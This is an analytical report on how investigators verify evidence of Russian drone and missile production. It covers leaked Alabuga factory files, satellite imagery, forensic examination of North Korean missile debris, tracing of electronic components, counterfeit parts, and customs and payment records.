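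Satellite images test the documents best when the documents predict something specific. According to internal papers, a building called Synergy 13.1 would start making engines in April 2024. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Imagery Update*, counted over 200 cars outside it that August, far more than in June, which shows that the building was busy. But they saw no sign of the foundry that engine-making requires, and suggested that another company might be casting the parts. Russian state television did not show engines being made at Alabuga until July 2025.

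A leaked document can also be genuine even if the plans in it were never carried out. A slide from late 2022 or early 2023 shows a planned hexagonal explosives plant covering 16,000 square metres. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga's Shahed 136 (Geran 2) Warheads*, searched images of a wide area around the zone and found no such plant by April 2024. The likely reason is that Alabuga had decided to buy warheads from established Russian arms makers, as a second batch of leaked slides indicated.

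Markings on wreckage are harder for a leaker to fake than documents. Iranian-made Shaheds carry serial numbers beginning with M. In July 2023, two months after Alabuga was due to start making airframes under the plan, a drone appeared in Ukraine with the serial number Ы002, which begins with a Russian letter. By late October, Long War Journal had found one numbered Ы421. If the numbers run in order, Russia had made at least 420 of the new type, which supports the documents' account of the move to Russian airframes.

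Some figures that appear to match do not corroborate each other. The Moscow Times reported that Alabuga assembled around 70 drones in March 2023 and described this as consistent with a British count of at least 71 launches. But according to the Institute, Alabuga only began supplying the army in April, so the drones in the British count must have come directly from Iran.

### Genuine files with false contents

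Genuine factory documents can still be wrong, because the people who wrote them had superiors to please. The person who leaked the first files told The Washington Post that workers initially reassembled the Iranian drones on a warehouse floor. Managers then bought tables and spent a week taking photographs to persuade the defence ministry that assembly was well under way. An analyst who had only the photographs would have overestimated the factory's progress.

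The second batch of slides contains a clearer falsehood. One slide supposedly shows damage from a heavier, 90 kg warhead that struck a Ukrainian drone training centre in November 2023, but Albright and colleagues found that somebody had edited a picture taken before the attack. A satellite image from March 2024 shows the buildings largely destroyed, so the strike probably happened, although no sharp image from nearer the time confirms the date. The Institute could not directly confirm that these slides were authentic, and their source is unknown. A forger may have doctored the picture, but the factory also had a motive to do so, to advertise its new warhead.

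### Planned and actual output

In August 2023 the Institute concluded from the first files that Alabuga was at least a month behind schedule, had probably made bodies for no more than 300 drones and was unlikely to deliver 6,000 on time. But Alabuga appears to have delivered the 6,000 about a year early.

The evidence for this comes from the sky over Ukraine. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024), in *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, added up the launches that Ukraine's air force reported and subtracted about 1,100 drones that Russia had fired before Alabuga began deliveries. For the end of August 2024 this gives:

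7,550 − 1,100 = 6,450 drones

About 600 of these were the Iranian drones that Alabuga had only reassembled. The same method gives the Institute's figure of about 4,500 by late April 2024.

| Date | Due under the plan | Estimated deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1,700 to 1,900 | 2,900 |
| End of April 2024 | 2,400 to 2,800 | 4,500 |
| End of August 2024 | 3,200 to 3,700 | 6,450 |
| September 2025 | 6,000 | – |

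The planned figures are based on an assumed steady pace within each stage. They are given as ranges because Long War Journal puts the end of stage two in February 2024, while the Institute's figures imply December 2023.

The method assumes that Russia launches every drone Alabuga makes and that every drone launched comes from Alabuga, but neither assumption is quite true. The estimate could be too low because Ukraine reports only the drones it detects and Russia may hold some in reserve. *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory* (Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alabuga made more than 5,700 drones from January to September 2024, about 1,000 more than Ukraine counted in that period.

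Other errors would make the estimate too high. Russia began launching cheap decoys that summer, and Iran may have kept delivering finished drones to the army. Russia also opened a second production line for Shahed copies in Izhevsk, according to an Odessa Journal report on an article by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The serial numbers suggest that something similar happened in 2023. The Institute's estimate implies that Alabuga made an average of 256 airframes a month from April, or about 1,800 by the end of October, which is more than four times the highest Ы number then known. Investigators may not have seen the later numbers, or some drones may have belonged to another series, since at least one carried the letter K.

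The conclusion that Alabuga was ahead of schedule holds even with quite large errors. The factory would have been merely on schedule in August 2024 only if more than 40 per cent of the drones attributed to it had come from elsewhere. The month in which it reached 6,000 drones is much less certain.

### How much the factory makes now

Satellite images from 2025 and 2026 show the site growing very quickly. Bermudez and colleagues count up to 116 buildings in the drone complex, which began as the two halls. Sebastian and colleagues found 15 dormitory-type buildings in images from February 2025 and at least 104, many unfinished, by 12 July. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) takes its figure from Radio Liberty, which measured the zone's growth in the year to May 2026. In September, NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (2026)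 cited a German newspaper's report that the expansion covered more than 1,000 hectares, and The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that analysts had spotted underground workshops under construction.

Floor space is a poor guide to output. Two production buildings finished in about September 2024 added 55 per cent to the 76,000 square metres of the two original halls. If reports of current output are right, production has risen about twelvefold since the first eight months of 2024. More shifts, bought-in parts and the surrounding warehouses could explain the difference, but none of these can be measured from images of the roofs. Bermudez and colleagues acknowledge that images alone cannot confirm production rates.

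The published figures describe different things:

| Source of the figure | Drones per month | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 agreement | 200 | Planned capacity at Alabuga |
| Launches, January to August 2024 | 444 | Estimated output |
| Alabuga's director, July 2025 | About 1,800 | Claimed output, if "planned" meant 2,400 a year |
| Reports cited by Bermudez and colleagues, March 2026 | Over 5,500 | Reported output, which the images can't confirm |
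| Ukrainian intelligence, 2026 | 5,000, plus 4,200 decoys | Russia's national plan for the year |
| Leaked Rosatom documents, September 2026 | About 3,000 | Starting point implied by a plan for 2029 |

The director, Timur Shagivaleev, said on state television that the factory made nine times more than originally planned, but he did not say over what period. The Ukrainian figures come from Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* and cover all of Russia's long-range drones. The last row is calculated from figures in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), which reports that a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 per cent. If both figures describe the same increase, output before it was about 36,000 a year.

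Alabuga probably makes thousands of drones a month, since Russia launched nearly 5,500 Shaheds and similar drones in June 2025. But that count includes other models and perhaps drones from other factories, and a plan for 60,000 drones is not evidence that Russia has built them. Plans can also understate production, since Alabuga made far more drones than the plan in the first leak called for.

### Motives, gaps and old information

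The person who gave the files to The Washington Post opposed the war and hoped that publicity would bring sanctions and slow production. This motive could have influenced which files the newspaper received, though it is no reason to think them false. Someone seeking sanctions would naturally choose documents that name suppliers and show a dependence on Western chips. The files also have gaps that may be unintentional. For example, they include a question to Iran about which countries supplied its electronics, but no answer.

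The largest error came from the documents' age. They ended in spring 2023, when the factory was still struggling to start. They recorded a 37-day delay and indicated that about a quarter of the drones shipped from Iran had arrived damaged. These reports were probably true, but they were a poor basis for forecasting the next two years.

The leak didn't bring the quick response its source wanted. Albright and Burkhard (2023), in *Visible Progress at Russia's Shahed Drone Production Site*, noted that three months later the company running the project still wasn't on any public American or allied sanctions list. Seltzer and Caves (2024), in *Alabuga Drone Plant*, found that most sanctions on connected companies came well after production had begun.

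### The leaks of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders have checked some of the later leaks much more thoroughly than others. One of the better-supported leaks is an internal construction presentation published in July 2025. Sebastian and colleagues matched its aerial pictures to Alabuga, and their satellite images showed the same dormitories under construction. This confirms the location and the building work, but not what the future residents would do.

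In December 2025 the Molfar Institute, a Ukrainian investigative group, published files about drone tests in Kazakhstan and Türkiye. UNITED24 Media's *Leaked Files Reveal Russia Testing Shahed Drones Abroad Using European SIM Cards* links the files to a drone resembling a Shahed that was found intact in western Kazakhstan in March 2025. The discovery is consistent with the files, but the drone could also have landed there after straying off course. The article describes no other check on the documents. The Rosatom papers of September 2026 will be hard to verify until the carbon-fibre plant is built or abandoned.

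Several leaks in 2026 consisted mainly of personal data. RBC-Ukraine's *У мережу злили дані 20 тисяч співробітників "Алабуги", де збирають "Шахеди* (2026) reports a leaked database of about 20,000 workers. BlackSeaNews (2026) describes a website with the details of more than 6,000 people who, according to the leakers, are connected to the zone. 24 Kanal (2026) reports that in September a group published the phone numbers and email addresses of several thousand students and promised to seek restrictions on those involved in drone production.

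Using such data is much harder to justify than using a contract or a floor plan. Some of the people exposed may have had little choice about their work. *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024) found that the company recruited mainly people aged 16 to 22 and hired immigrant workers under false pretences. A wrong entry could also expose somebody who never worked there. Using stolen files may encourage further thefts, and publishing an identifiable document can endanger its source. The first leaker was already at risk, since the employer had seized the passports of skilled staff.

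Investigators could learn much about production from these databases without using names. They could count the profiles by job and starting date, then compare the totals with the staffing plan and dormitory capacity. The reported 20,000 profiles roughly match the 20,000 workers Bermudez and colleagues think the finished housing could hold. The match would be more informative if the database separated current workers from former staff and applicants.

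## Identifying weapons and tracing their parts from debris

Unlike the Alabuga files, which recorded what managers planned to build, debris comes from weapons that were fired. It can show who made a weapon and sometimes when. Investigators can also trace the electronic parts inside back towards the companies that sold them, but they usually can't establish the parts' full route to the weapons factory. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which has examined weapons in Ukraine since 2018, has done much of the public work on this debris.

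### How investigators examine a wreck

CAR's investigators handle the debris themselves and don't rely on photographs that other people post online. According to Conflict Armament Research's *Field Work*, it is often hard to verify where such pictures come from. They also seldom show the markings inside a weapon, which tracing depends on. An examination has five steps:

1. Ukrainian authorities give the investigators access to debris from a strike.
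2. The investigators photograph each item, log the date and place, and record its markings, including those on the circuit boards.
3. They compare the shapes, dimensions and markings with those of weapons whose maker they know.
4. If a part has useful markings, CAR may send a trace request to its manufacturer or to a government that handled the export.
5. Before releasing a case on its public database, Conflict Armament Research considers any objections that governments raise within 28 days. Afterwards, anyone involved can still contest it.

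In other wars, CAR also interviews fighters and collects packing lists and cargo papers. A missile arrives without fighters to interview or papers to collect, so CAR has to identify it from its remains alone.

Outsiders can check only some of this work. CAR hides many markings in its published photographs and often withholds the names of manufacturers while tracing their parts. This probably helps keep manufacturers cooperative, but it means nobody else can repeat a trace.

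The chain of custody also has a gap at the start, because Ukrainian officials hold the debris before CAR sees it, and Ukraine has an interest in what CAR finds. Planting false evidence would be difficult, though, because a forger would need a rocket motor and tail section of the right design.

### The missile that hit Kharkiv

On 2 January 2024, a ballistic missile struck Kharkiv, Ukraine. *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024) describes what a Conflict Armament Research team found when it examined the rocket motor and tail on 10 and 11 January. The main alternative to a North Korean missile was the Iskander, a similar Russian missile, so the team compared the debris with Iskanders recovered in Ukraine.

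| Feature | What the team found | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 110 cm across, against about 95 cm for an Iskander | Not an Iskander |
| Jet vane actuators, which steer the missile by redirecting its exhaust | A different size, shape and construction from the Iskander's | Not an Iskander |
| Front of the motor | A disc with 20 evenly spaced bolts | Matches an official photograph from a North Korean factory |
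| Barometer | One handwritten Korean character on a label | Somebody who writes Korean probably handled it |
| Several other parts | The number 112 | A North Korean factory or the year 2023 |

The first two features rule out the Iskander but don't point to North Korea, while the bolts are more specific. CAR had no North Korean missile to measure, so for reference it used official North Korean pictures from the February 11 plant, where the country reportedly assembles these missiles.

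The Korean character would be weak evidence alone, since South Koreans use the same alphabet. The number 112 appeared on all four actuators, inside the motor and on a battery label, but at first its meaning was uncertain. It might have referred to the plant's name, although Koreans normally write the month before the day, which would make 11 February 211. It could also be a date in North Korea's Juche calendar, which counts 1912 as year 1:

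112 + 1911 = 2023

*North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (Conflict Armament Research, 2024) reports that two actuators from a missile that fell near Kyiv on 18 August 2024 carried the number 113. The change from 112 to 113 with the new year shows that the number is a year in North Korea's calendar rather than a factory's name, so 112 means 2023 and 113 means 2024.

CAR could not tell whether the Kharkiv missile was a KN-23 or a KN-24, which North Korea calls the Hwasong-11A and Hwasong-11B. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report with CAR for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, estimates the KN-23's range at 800 km and the KN-24's at 410 km. Either could have reached Kharkiv, which is about 30 km from the Russian border. By April 2025 CAR had documented ten of these missiles and still described them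 as either KN-23s or KN-24s.

Experts at a forensic institute in Kyiv found other differences from Russian missiles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why low quality North Korean missiles still pose major threat to Ukraine*. They said the metal rusted quickly and the welding looked like a beginner's. Poor workmanship is only weak evidence that a missile is North Korean, because a hurried Russian factory could also weld badly.

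The first identification matters most because CAR used the Kharkiv debris as a reference for later ones. In August 2024, it matched actuators, a nozzle, a tail section and a cable channel from newly fallen missiles to parts it had examined the previous winter. If the Kharkiv missile had not been North Korean, CAR would have misidentified the later missiles too. The 113 mark reduces that risk because it fits the North Korean calendar, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of the parts.

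### What the UN experts could confirm

The three UN experts who travelled to Ukraine in April 2024 also concluded that the Kharkiv debris came from a Hwasong-11 series missile, a term that covers both the KN-23 and the KN-24. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* relays a Reuters account of their 32-page report. The experts could not independently verify where the missile was launched or who fired it. Trajectory data pointed to a launch from inside Russia, but those data came from Ukraine, a party to the war.

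Debris such as a tail section can identify the factory that made a weapon, but it often doesn't show who launched it. This makes little practical difference here, because nobody has suggested a plausible user other than Russia.

The experts examined the same object as CAR, so their conclusion reduces the risk that CAR misread the evidence, but it doesn't remove the gap in custody before either team arrived.

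Russia rejected both findings. Its state news agency TASS quoted a UN source who said that "core specialists" had not prepared the UN report. When CAR's director, Jonah Leff, briefed the Security Council in June 2024, Russia's ambassador called the claims "absolutely false" and questioned the examiners' expertise, according to ABC News' *Research expert tells UN it has 'irrefutably' established missile debris in Ukraine*. In these accounts, Russia offered no other explanation for the diameter, the bolts or the marks.

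### Identifying the Iranian drones

Investigators had already used the same approach on drones. Conflict Armament Research's *Ukraine*, a list of its reports on the war, includes a November 2022 report that traced the drones to Iran. In 2023 the US Defense Intelligence Agency published photographs of wreckage from Ukraine beside photographs of Iranian drones, including some recovered after attacks in the Middle East.

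Anyone can check a visual comparison, because the evidence is published with it. But matching shapes show only a common design, which became a problem when Russia began making its own Shaheds. In July 2023 CAR examined two Geran-2s and found that some design details and key parts differed from those in earlier wrecks. It concluded that Russia had started domestic production. The first known drone with a Russian-letter serial number appeared the same month.

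Parts can identify individual Iranian suppliers. CAR established in April 2023 that the Iranian company Mado made the engines in Shahed-136s. That July it named another, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two types of component. Sarmad was not on any UN, EU or American sanctions list at the time. But an Iranian engine doesn't prove that Iran built the whole drone, because under the second stage of the Alabuga plan, Iran was to supply engines for airframes built in Russia.

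Hayes reports that CAR found a Japanese part in a Shahed-136 in Ukraine in 2023. UN experts on Yemen had seen the same model of part in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer's records showed that the parts came from one production batch, which it had sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The paperwork listed a Chinese electronics firm as the user. Parts from one batch sold to one buyer suggest that the drones shared a supply line. A similar shape is weaker evidence, because one drone could be a copy of the other.

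### Dating a transfer

Many electronic parts carry a date code, often the year and week of manufacture. A weapon can't have been assembled before its newest part was made, so its transfer must have happened between the newest date code and the strike.

| Weapon | Newest dated part | Used or found | Longest possible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at Kharkiv | March 2023 | 2 January 2024 | 10 months |
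| Missile near Kyiv | 2024 | 18 August 2024 | 7½ months |
| Iranian Shahed-136 | 9 to 15 January 2023 | 22 April 2023 | 3½ months |
| North Korean artillery rocket | 1977 | By June 2024 | About 47 years |

The March 2023 date comes from Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024). The Shahed's newest part was a voltage converter from a Chinese company. Iran probably installed the converter well within three months of its manufacture, since the drone then had to travel from Iran to Russia and on to the front.

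This drone is one of the rare cases in which investigators can answer the legal question about Iran from debris. If CAR is right that Iran made it and the date code is genuine, Iran sent it after early January 2023, at a time when transfers of such drones needed the Security Council's approval. That would also contradict Tehran's statement that it had sent drones only before the invasion.

The method doesn't work for old stock. Leff told the Council that Ukrainian forces had seized a rocket made in 1977. He could only suggest that it came from a recent consignment, on the grounds that CAR hadn't seen that type on the battlefield before. The shells shipped from Najin pose the same problem if North Korea took them from old stockpiles.

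By CAR's own dates, the Kharkiv missile was at most ten months old, so its debris had already shown use within months of production. But according to ABC News' *Researcher*, Leff in December 2024 described the later missile, with the 113 mark, as the first public evidence of use within "months, not years" of production.

### Following the parts

By April 2025 CAR had documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine and sent more than 1,500 trace requests. It doesn't ask about every part, partly because this would overwhelm the companies and governments that have to answer.

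The Kharkiv missile alone contained more than 290 foreign electronic components, mostly from its navigation system. They were of 50 models and bore the marks of 26 companies based in eight countries or territories. Half had readable date codes.

Counts of parts from different sources aren't always comparable. LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 weapons systems. That averages about 29 per system, a tenth of the 290 that CAR counted in one North Korean missile. The agency may count each component model once, while CAR counted every piece.

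The trace Hayes describes in the most detail involves two parts from the navigation systems of North Korean missiles. CAR found these parts in three missiles, one documented in March 2024 and two that September.

1. Both parts led to the same manufacturer in the European Union.
2. The manufacturer had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. It made one in November 2017 and shipped it that December. It made the other in March 2021 and shipped it in April.
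3. For the March 2024 missile, the trace identified three wholesalers in China as the reported customers.
4. CAR then searched for links between those wholesalers and North Korea.

One wholesaler had taken part in trade shows on the China-North Korea border since at least 2009, and Kim Jong Il reportedly visited the company in the mid-2000s. Another wholesaler was a customer for the parts found in both March and September. These are good reasons to investigate the two companies, but they don't show that either one sold the parts to North Korea.

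There is no public record of the last step, from a Chinese wholesaler to the North Korean factory. Damien Spleeters of CAR confirmed that the "last known custodians are Chinese companies", in a CNN report that Egypt Independent republished. CAR also found no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of the sales. Customs data on importers can sometimes help trace parts further.

### Why the trails meet at a few distributors

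Hundreds of the supply chains that CAR investigated led to a handful of large distributors, largely because of how companies sell electronics. A missile builder who needs 50 models of chip from 26 companies has no reason to approach each company, because a distributor stocks products from many of them. Smaller traders buy from the distributor and resell to anyone who pays. Most of the middlemen in CAR's cases had no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments.

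This makes distributors a useful place to stop the trade. One distributor that checks its customers properly may interrupt the supply of parts from dozens of manufacturers. But a distributor's frequent appearance in traces isn't evidence of wrongdoing. A company that handles a third of all legitimate sales would turn up in about a third of the traces even if smugglers spread their purchases the same way ordinary buyers do. To show that smugglers prefer it, investigators would have to compare its share of the traces with its share of the ordinary market, and CAR has published no such comparison.

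### Parts without serial numbers

A trace request works best when an item has a unique serial number. Most cheap electronic components don't have one. A chip may carry only a model number and a production batch code, which thousands of identical chips share.

Suppose a manufacturer sells one batch of relays to four distributors, each with 50 customers for that relay. A relay found in a missile could then have gone to any of 200 buyers, not counting resales. A serial number could reduce the 200 to one if each seller had recorded it. AI servers carry serial numbers, so this obstacle is smaller for them.

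In January 2025 CAR asked a European company about a relay from a North Korean missile. The company said it mass-produced the relays without serial numbers, sold them through several distributors for many civilian uses, and could not track later sales, including those online.

Investigators can partly overcome this by comparing the customer lists for several parts. Suppose there are 2,000 wholesalers, and the batches for three parts each reached 200 of them. If the lists were unrelated, a wholesaler would have a one in ten chance of being on each list and a one in 1,000 chance of being on all three. About two wholesalers would appear on all three by coincidence, leaving roughly three candidates, including the real supplier, instead of 200. In practice, the largest wholesalers appear on most lists, so a match on a small company is more informative.

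### How often a trace succeeds

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) cannot compel anyone to answer its trace requests. It sent 3,087 requests worldwide from 2015 to 2019 and received 1,238 responses, or 40 per cent, according to its *A Case For Tracing*. About a quarter of the useful responses led to another request further along the supply chain, which means that at most about one request in ten led to a further one.

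A trace is less likely to succeed the more companies it depends on. If each company had an independent 40 per cent chance of replying, only about 6 per cent of traces would get through three companies. Seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of CAR's requests, and with a 95 per cent reply rate at each step, about 86 per cent of traces would get through. Investigators are therefore likely to be able to trace a part through Europe but lose track of it once it leaves, whether or not anything illegal happened outside Europe.

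Even someone who answers a trace request honestly may not have the records. In 30 per cent of attempted traces, the records no longer existed or nobody could obtain them, sometimes because the company that held them had closed. Of the recovered weapons whose age CAR could establish, 71 per cent were more than 20 years old, the period for which states should keep export records under an international agreement. Age is less of a problem for recent chips than for rifles.

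Tracing rarely establishes exactly where an item left lawful hands. Conflict Armament Research's *Diversion Digest 01* (2018) reports that the organisation had done so in 1,072 of 11,093 cases by 2018, just under 10 per cent. Most of those cases involved guns and ammunition from other wars, so the rate for missile parts may differ. Hayes gives the number of requests sent from Ukraine but not the share that produced a complete chain.

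### Counterfeit parts

In its first reports on North Korean missiles, CAR identified companies by the marks on the parts and warned that the companies' replies might change its findings. By September 2026 it had examined 11 of the missiles and sent 147 trace requests to manufacturers, according to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026), a news report on its latest study. The replies did change the findings, as 42 of the 81 parts that CAR traced (52 per cent) were counterfeit or suspected to be. The share was lower for Iranian weapons (16 per cent) and Russian ones (about 20 per cent).

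Manufacturers recognise fake components by a wrong font or logo, a misplaced mark or a casing of the wrong shape. Some fakes carry dates from before the company existed. One American company rejected as fake a batch of transistors from a missile that struck the Poltava region in December 2024, because the casing, the position of the marks and the serial numbers were all wrong.

A counterfeit part ends the trace, because the company whose brand it carries never sold it and has no record of the buyer. It can also mislead investigators about dates, since a counterfeiter who prints a false brand on a chip can print a false date code too. If the newest codes in the Kharkiv missile were fake, its electronics wouldn't show that North Korea assembled it after March 2023. The North Korean 112 marks would still point to 2023, though not to a month.

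The figure of 42 out of 81 is too uncertain to apply to all the parts in these missiles. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Investigators may have asked about parts that looked odd. Companies also have more reason to reply when a part is fake, because the answer clears them. Militarnyi reproduces a chart in which 38 of 50 responses (76 per cent) reported confirmed or suspected fakes, which shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

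*North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (Sokolin, 2026) presents the fake parts in North Korean missiles as a sign that sanctions limit the country's access to originals. That is plausible, but ordinary buyers who use unofficial sellers also receive fakes. We can't tell how many of the fakes in the missiles are due to sanctions without knowing how often those buyers receive fakes. Militarnyi adds that bad parts help explain why many of the missiles went off course in early 2024. To test this, investigators would need to know whether missiles with more fakes landed farther from their targets.

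### Chips from dishwashers

According to Hayes, no evidence has emerged that directly supports the best-known claim about parts in Russian weapons, that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, made the claim at a Senate hearing in May 2022, and politicians in the United States and Europe repeated it widely.

If a missile and a kitchen appliance contain the same model of chip, that shows only that both manufacturers use it. To show that a missile's chip came out of a dishwasher, an investigator would need signs of earlier use, such as old solder, or a trace that ended at an appliance maker. People understandably believed that the chips in Russian missiles came from appliances, because the missiles contain ordinary commercial chips, and some of the same models may well be in kitchen appliances.

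The traces that CAR and others have published lead to distributors rather than dismantled refrigerators. IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* describes an Austrian motion sensor, made in 2024, that went to a Hong Kong company that July and later turned up in a Russian drone. This matters for judging sanctions, because a country that buys new chips through Hong Kong is not close to running out, as one that takes them from refrigerators would be.

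Claims that these weapons contain mostly American parts need similar care. In the Kharkiv missile, 75 per cent of the foreign components bore the marks of companies incorporated in the United States, but the share was 48 per cent across all the North Korean missiles that CAR had documented by April 2025. Both figures count brands, so they may include counterfeits and chips that American companies designed but factories in other countries made.

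Date codes can also exaggerate how quickly Russia replaced foreign parts after the invasion, because foreign parts take longer to arrive. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 per cent of those dated 2023. Some replacement probably did occur. But Russia built the missile between April and June 2024, so a Russian chip from late 2023 could easily have reached the factory in time, while a foreign chip of the same age might still have been with a middleman. A fairer test would compare missiles built in different years and count all their parts, whatever the date.

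### The debris that investigators never see

The 11 missiles that CAR examined are a small share of the North Korean missiles that Russia has fired, about 7 per cent based on the total of around 150 in Mukhina (2026), *North Korea has fired around 150 ballistic missiles at Ukraine*. They are also not a random sample, because CAR can examine only what Ukrainian authorities recover and make available, and only the parts that survive the explosion of a warhead of about 500 kg.

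The surviving debris may also overrepresent missiles that failed. A missile that breaks up in flight or fails to explode probably leaves more readable electronics than one that works. If counterfeit parts make failure more likely, their share in the debris would be higher than their share across all the missiles.

Damage also makes drone parts harder to identify. Investigators examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones but could identify the brand of only about 1,400. All but 15 of these, or 99 per cent, were foreign. Hayes reasonably concludes that the drones depend on foreign parts, but the 99 per cent figure applies only to parts with readable marks. If every unidentified part were Russian or Iranian, the foreign share would be about 70 per cent. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that investigators had established production dates for only two of the microchips found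 in a newer Russian drone, the Geran-5.

The evidence also comes late. The United States had accused Russia of firing North Korean missiles before CAR published its findings on Kharkiv. When missiles hit Zaporizhzhia on 11 August 2026, President Zelensky said that some were North Korean. The claim was still unconfirmed a day later, according to Chapple's *The North Korean Missiles Russia Is Using Against Ukraine*. Tracing components takes even longer. CAR documented the European part in a missile more than six years after it left for Hong Kong in December 2017, which is enough time for a trader to close one company and open another.

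Missiles that Russia keeps in storage leave no debris at all, and neither do AI chips running in a data centre.

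## Following payments, companies and customs records

A weapon can leave records even if nobody fires it, because its maker had to buy parts and somebody usually had to pay for the finished product. Investigators therefore search trade data, company registers and evidence of payments. These records let them start from a suspect company and look up its purchases, whereas a trace request starts from a part.

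### The records and how they fit together

| Record | What it lists | Where investigators get it |
|---|---|---|
| Customs entries and bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for cargo) | Sender, receiver, tariff code, weight, declared value | Data sellers, some governments, leaks |
| Company registers | Directors, owners, address, former names | Government registries |
| Payment evidence | Payer, payee, bank, amount, date | Leaked contracts and invoices, court filings, sanctions notices, cryptocurrency ledgers |

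A tariff code is a number for a class of goods. Its first six digits mean the same thing almost everywhere, so an investigator can search several countries' data at once. For example, 8407.10 covers aircraft engines in both Turkish and Russian records.

Seltzer and Caves combined all three kinds of record in their study of the Alabuga drone plant:

1. Sanctions notices named companies connected to the plant.
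2. Commercial trade data listed those companies' imports. Several had dozens or hundreds of transactions in 2023 and 2024, chiefly with China, Turkey and some Western countries.
3. The tariff codes showed which imports were sensitive, including aircraft engines, ball bearings and cameras.
4. Two Chinese suppliers appeared in the records of more than one Alabuga-related company.
5. Company records added links that trade data can't show. The director of Albatross, the drone maker in the Alabuga zone, also ran Geomir, a company that develops drones and navigation technology.

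A shared director is a good lead, but a shared address may mean very little because one registration agent can use the same address for hundreds of unrelated companies. According to Hayes, a Hong Kong company needs no physical office, and its owner need not live in Hong Kong.

Contracts can reveal middlemen who don't appear in the trade data. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Company Drake Procurements for JSC Alabuga* describes a purchase of Chinese drones. An Alabuga subsidiary agreed to pay Drake, a company in the same zone, the equivalent of $5.26 million. On the same day, Drake agreed to buy the drones for $4.31 million. The $950,000 difference had to cover customs, transport and Drake's profit. Drake would be paid a fixed price in roubles but owed its supplier dollars, so it ran into trouble when the rouble fell.

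### A navigation company changes suppliers

Customs data are most useful when investigators already know which company to search for. Conflict Armament Research found the same satellite-navigation unit, the SN-99, in several models of Russian missile and identified KB Navis as its maker. Hayes then used commercial trade records to examine the company's imports. KB Navis had bought navigation equipment from a subsidiary in Europe, but its European purchases stopped immediately after February 2022. Over the same period, its purchases of navigation equipment and microelectronics from one company in China increased significantly.

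China and Hong Kong already supplied a large part of KB Navis's imports before the invasion, and their share grew in 2023 and 2024. A supplier's share can grow without any extra sales. If a company buys 60 units from China and 40 from Europe and then loses its European supplier, China's share rises from 60 to 100 per cent. In this case, sales by the Chinese company did rise, so KB Navis probably replaced at least some of what it had lost, though the published shares don't show how much.

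Goods shipped from China may have originated elsewhere. The Russian company JSC Morion makes oscillators, which keep electronic circuits in time, and Conflict Armament Research has found them in Iskander, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles. Trade data show suppliers in Europe, North America and Asia sending goods to a company in China, which ships them on to Morion. Someone who looked only at the last leg would count all of this as trade with China. Morion kept importing this way after the United States and the EU sanctioned it.

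### What tariff codes can't separate

In February 2024 the G7 and the EU updated a list of 50 tariff codes for goods that Russian arms makers are especially likely to want. Hayes reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the parts from a Russian cruise missile, a North Korean missile and Shahed-type drones fell outside the list, so it covers the right kinds of goods.

A customs code that covers weapons parts also covers many harmless goods. Code 8482.10 includes ball bearings for both drone engines and washing machines. Code 8517.62, which Seltzer and Caves found among the imports of companies in the Alabuga zone, includes ordinary network routers. AI servers share their codes with other computers.

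Suppose 10,000 shipments of listed goods enter a country in a year, and 200 of them go to arms makers. An investigator who selects shipments by customs code alone will find 49 unrelated shipments for every one that goes to an arms maker. The recipient's name narrows the search much more, which is why arms makers buy through front companies.

### The price of the Iranian drones

Files hacked from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian front company, contain the fullest public evidence of payment for any of these arms transfers. According to C4ADS, the November 2022 agreement set a total price of 108.5 billion roubles, or about $1.75 billion, for 6,000 drone kits and the technology to make more.

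WikIran's *Game of Drones* (2024), from a site that publishes leaked Iranian documents, reports that Iran first asked for $375,000 per drone and settled for $193,000. Defense One's *Russia may be trying to build 10,000 attack drones a year* (2024) gives the same two figures. At the agreed price, the kits would cost:

6,000 × $193,000 = $1.16 billion

That leaves about $590 million for technology, training and other services. Dividing the whole contract by 6,000 gives $292,000 per drone, which overstates the agreed price of a kit by half.

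Estimates of the cost of making a drone are well below $193,000. C4ADS cites Iranian figures of $30,000 to $50,000, and The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* reports a projected cost of about $48,800 once Russia made nearly everything itself.

A smaller order would have cost more per drone. Online.ua's *Hackers learned the actual value of Iranian Shaheds for Russia* puts the price at 18 million roubles ($290,000) per drone for an order of 2,000. C4ADS prints "8 million rubles" beside the same dollar figure, which must be a misprint, because the contract's other prices imply about 62 roubles to the dollar. The later production plan needed Iranian parts for only 1,932 drones, close to the size of that order. At $290,000 each, those would cost $560 million, less than half the original bill for kits. It is unclear whether the two sides changed the price when they changed the plan.

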